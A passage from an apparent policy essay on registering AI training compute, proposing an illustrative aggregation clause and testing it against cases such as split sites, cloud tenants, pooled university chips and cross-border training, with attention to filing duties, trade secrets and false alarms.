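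HSF Kramer considers the single question too simple and prefers to look for signs that appeared in real cases, such as an agent with no economic interest of its own, full payment before approval, or ownership that transfers once approval arrives. It thinks companies have no obligation to structure a deal so that they must report it, and may even set a price just below the threshold to avoid a filing, since the deal really is that small.

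That last point should carry over, so the clause should cover only arrangements that change the paperwork but not the computing. A developer that builds a single cluster of 45,000 H100s because 51,000 would require registration has a smaller cluster, which is a normal effect of a threshold. The clause also shouldn't treat common arrangements as suspicious in themselves. According to a lawyer's letter in the FTC's files, the merger office didn't presume avoidance when companies moved assets into a subsidiary before a sale, and rentals and joint ventures should be treated the same way.

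### An illustrative clause

The following wording is an illustration. It uses the threshold from the three-site example and counts dense operations on 8-bit numbers.

> (1) A person must register if, on any day, the AI chips that it controls or has the sole use of, wherever they are, can together perform more than 10^20 operations per second. The chips of companies under common control count together. A chip in the sole use of an unrelated customer counts toward the customer, not the owner. (2) Chips that take part in one training run at the same time also count together, whoever controls them. If sites that are training models repeatedly exchange large amounts of data, the regulator shall presume that they are taking part in one run unless the person directing the training shows otherwise. (3) The regulator shall disregard an arrangement if its main purpose is to avoid or delay registration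 and the person who would otherwise have to register still directs the computing, pays for it and bears its risks. Keeping the true total below the threshold is not avoidance. (4) The person who directs a training run files for all the chips in it. If several people direct it, they name one of them to file, and each is responsible until they do. Every owner tells the regulator which of its chips took part and when. (5) The regulator shall hear the person concerned before it imposes a penalty or restricts the use of any chips.

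In the three-site example, Site A counts because the developer owns it, and Site C counts because the developer has sole use of it. Their combined capacity is about 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second, so the developer must register under the automatic sum. Nobody has to settle who controls the joint venture at Site B, a question that caused trouble under merger and air-permit law.

The paragraph on joint training then adds Site B, which brings the total to 2.4 × 10^20. The data passing over the private fibre would support the presumption, and the developer couldn't honestly rebut it. If the developer had never rented Site C, whether it had to register at all would depend on the joint-training paragraph. The regulator would then need traffic records from the two sites themselves, but the developer would have to register even if the regulator never obtained them.

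The avoidance paragraph isn't needed on these facts. It would matter if Site B belonged to a company with only token capital, the developer had paid for the chips, and each company claimed that the work there was its own. The developer has to register whatever its motive for using three sites, even if it just ran out of power. That is fair if registration is meant to identify who has this much computing.

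### Unrelated tenants in one cloud region

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 H100s on one campus, all connected by fast links, and rents 250 chips to each of 400 unrelated customers. Under the 2023 order's definition, the campus would have been one large cluster with a capacity of about 2 × 10^20 operations per second.

Under the illustrative clause, each customer counts its own 250 chips, about half a percent of the threshold. The cloud company counts only the chips that no customer has sole use of. No customer directs anyone else's work, so the paragraph on joint training doesn't combine their counts, and nobody registers a cluster.

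This result is right for the tenants, but the regulator wouldn't learn from the cluster register that the campus exists. A separate register of chips would fill that gap. The result can also change quickly if customers leave. Once the cloud company had more than about 50,500 chips at its own disposal, it would have to register, even if those chips were idle. Registration would then be something of a false alarm, but the company could start a very large training run the next morning.

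The cloud company also has to know that its tenants are unrelated. Two hundred accounts belonging to one corporate group would hold 50,000 chips, just under the threshold, and the group might have more chips elsewhere. Customer checks therefore have to record who controls each customer as well as each customer's name.

### Universities pooling chips for a shared model

Thirty universities each own 2,000 H100s and agree to train one model together. No university controls another, so a merger-style test would treat them as thirty small owners. Their combined capacity is about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, so the universities have to register if all the chips work on the run at once.

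Counting only the chips a run uses, rather than whole sites, makes a large difference here. If each university lends the project 600 chips and keeps the rest for its own research, the run uses 18,000 chips with about a third of the threshold capacity, so nobody has to file.

Exempting universities would give companies a reason to put a university's name on their projects, and a model trained by universities would be no less capable. A high threshold and a simple form would protect public research better than an exemption. Under the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips, though, two laboratories sharing a handful of servers could form a covered cluster, and it would be hard to answer people who think it wrong to apply a law for AI companies to public research.

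The universities also have to decide who files. Most shared projects have a coordinator who distributes the work and combines the results, and who is the natural person to file. The clause is a poor fit for volunteer networks with no coordinator, because it might make every participant responsible. Such networks still operate far below the scale used to train leading models, but a legislature that wanted to cover them would need a different filing rule.

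### Sites in two countries

A developer could train one model on 60,000 H100s split evenly between two countries. Neither site would reach the threshold alone, and if each country counted only the chips on its own territory, neither would require registration. The bank rule would be a poor guide here, because under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* section a financial institution includes only its domestic branches.

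The illustrative clause counts chips wherever they are, so both countries could require the developer to register the same cluster. Duplicate filings are a smaller problem than no filing at all, and the two regulators could agree to accept one form. They would also have to agree on which operations to count. The 60,000 chips have a capacity of about 1.2 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, but only half that in 16-bit operations, which puts the cluster below the threshold. The two countries may also define basic terms differently. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of hardware for enforcing treaties, leaves it to an international body to decide what counts as a "data center" for registration.

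Remote attestation helps across a border because a regulator can check a chip's signature from anywhere. But the regulator can't send an inspector abroad to look for chips missing from the report, and the second country may forbid the site's owner to hand over records. The regulator would have to rely on its power over the developer and on traffic records from the site in its own country. If the developer's only business in the regulator's country is renting chips, the regulator may be able to do little more than tell the cloud company to stop serving it. An aggregation rule can't solve this without an agreement between the governments.

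### Who should file

Existing laws give the duty to file to different people. A bank files for its customer, both sides of a merger notify, and each owner of a power plant certifies its own plant. For a divided cluster, the best choice is the person who directs the training run, because that person may be the only one who knows all the sites.

Owners can still report how their own chips were used. The cloud company at Site C can confirm that the developer used 40,000 of its chips between two dates, and the joint venture can do the same for Site B. Neither needs to know about the other. The regulator compares their statements with the developer's form and can ask about any differences. An owner that reports its own chips accurately shouldn't be liable for a total it couldn't have calculated.

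Joint ventures with two controlling owners lead to double counting, as in US merger law. Both owners should include the chips in their totals, since either might use them. The regulator can still avoid counting a chip twice if each chip has a single identity in the register, and attestation makes that identity hard to fake.

### Protecting trade secrets

A developer has good reasons to keep the size and timing of its training runs private, because competitors could work out when a model is due and thieves could learn where it is stored. A regulator can add up capacity without the code, the data or the model, so the law can require only the number and type of chips, their identities, the dates and the name of the person directing the run.

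Owners should send their figures directly to the regulator, not through the developer or one another. Otherwise, the joint venture partner would learn how much compute the developer rents elsewhere, which could affect the price the partner charges.

Seferis and Fist suggest that cloud companies could report customers by identifiers instead of legal names. This would protect small customers quite well but the largest less, because so few companies rent 40,000 chips at a time that a reader could almost identify the customer from the number. Keeping the largest customers' names secret would require limits on who can read the register and penalties for leaks.

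Settling a dispute about joint training is more intrusive, because the developer may have to produce logs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists classifying workloads reliably while preserving privacy as an unsolved problem, and adds that any method would have to keep up with changes in hardware, software and algorithms. Special hardware might eventually help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a device, built into a chip or added later, that would check compliance with a rule without revealing the workload, but some of its components don't exist yet. For now, an independent inspector could examine the logs at the developer's premises and report only whether the sites trained one model.

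### Would false alarms repeat the harm done in banking?

American agents seized lawful money from restaurants and farms after inferring an intent to evade from small deposits, usually without asking the owners first. A compute law can avoid both mistakes. Under the automatic sum, nobody has to infer intent from the size of a site, and a wrong result normally leads only to an unnecessary form. The paragraph on the regulator's response also requires a hearing before any penalty or restriction. The hearing is important because a developer whose chips stood idle for a month during an investigation could lose far more than the restaurant owners did.

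Seferis and Fist argue that unnecessary inspections are acceptable if they avoid missing a training run. This argument holds at a high threshold, because about 50,500 H100s cost some $1.6 billion at 2025 prices, and a company that owns or rents that many can afford legal help. The argument gets weaker as the threshold falls. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a rule that covered every data centre using more than a megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, might require tens of thousands of them to be registered, and many would have nothing to do with training large models.

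Regulators will face pressure to lower the threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. Lowering the threshold at that rate would bring it to about 1,900 H100s after three years, a size that many ordinary businesses and universities could have. Inflation has had a similar effect on the cash threshold.

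Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that regulators, knowing developers have a reason to stay just under a threshold, may start auditing companies close to it, at considerable cost and with no gain in safety. The illustrative clause reduces this temptation because a true total below the threshold breaks no rule, but some remains because an official can't tell from the number alone whether the total is complete. As with cash deposits, a figure slightly below the threshold shouldn't be enough to open an investigation. The regulator should have other evidence, such as chips missing from a report or heavy traffic to a site the developer didn't list.
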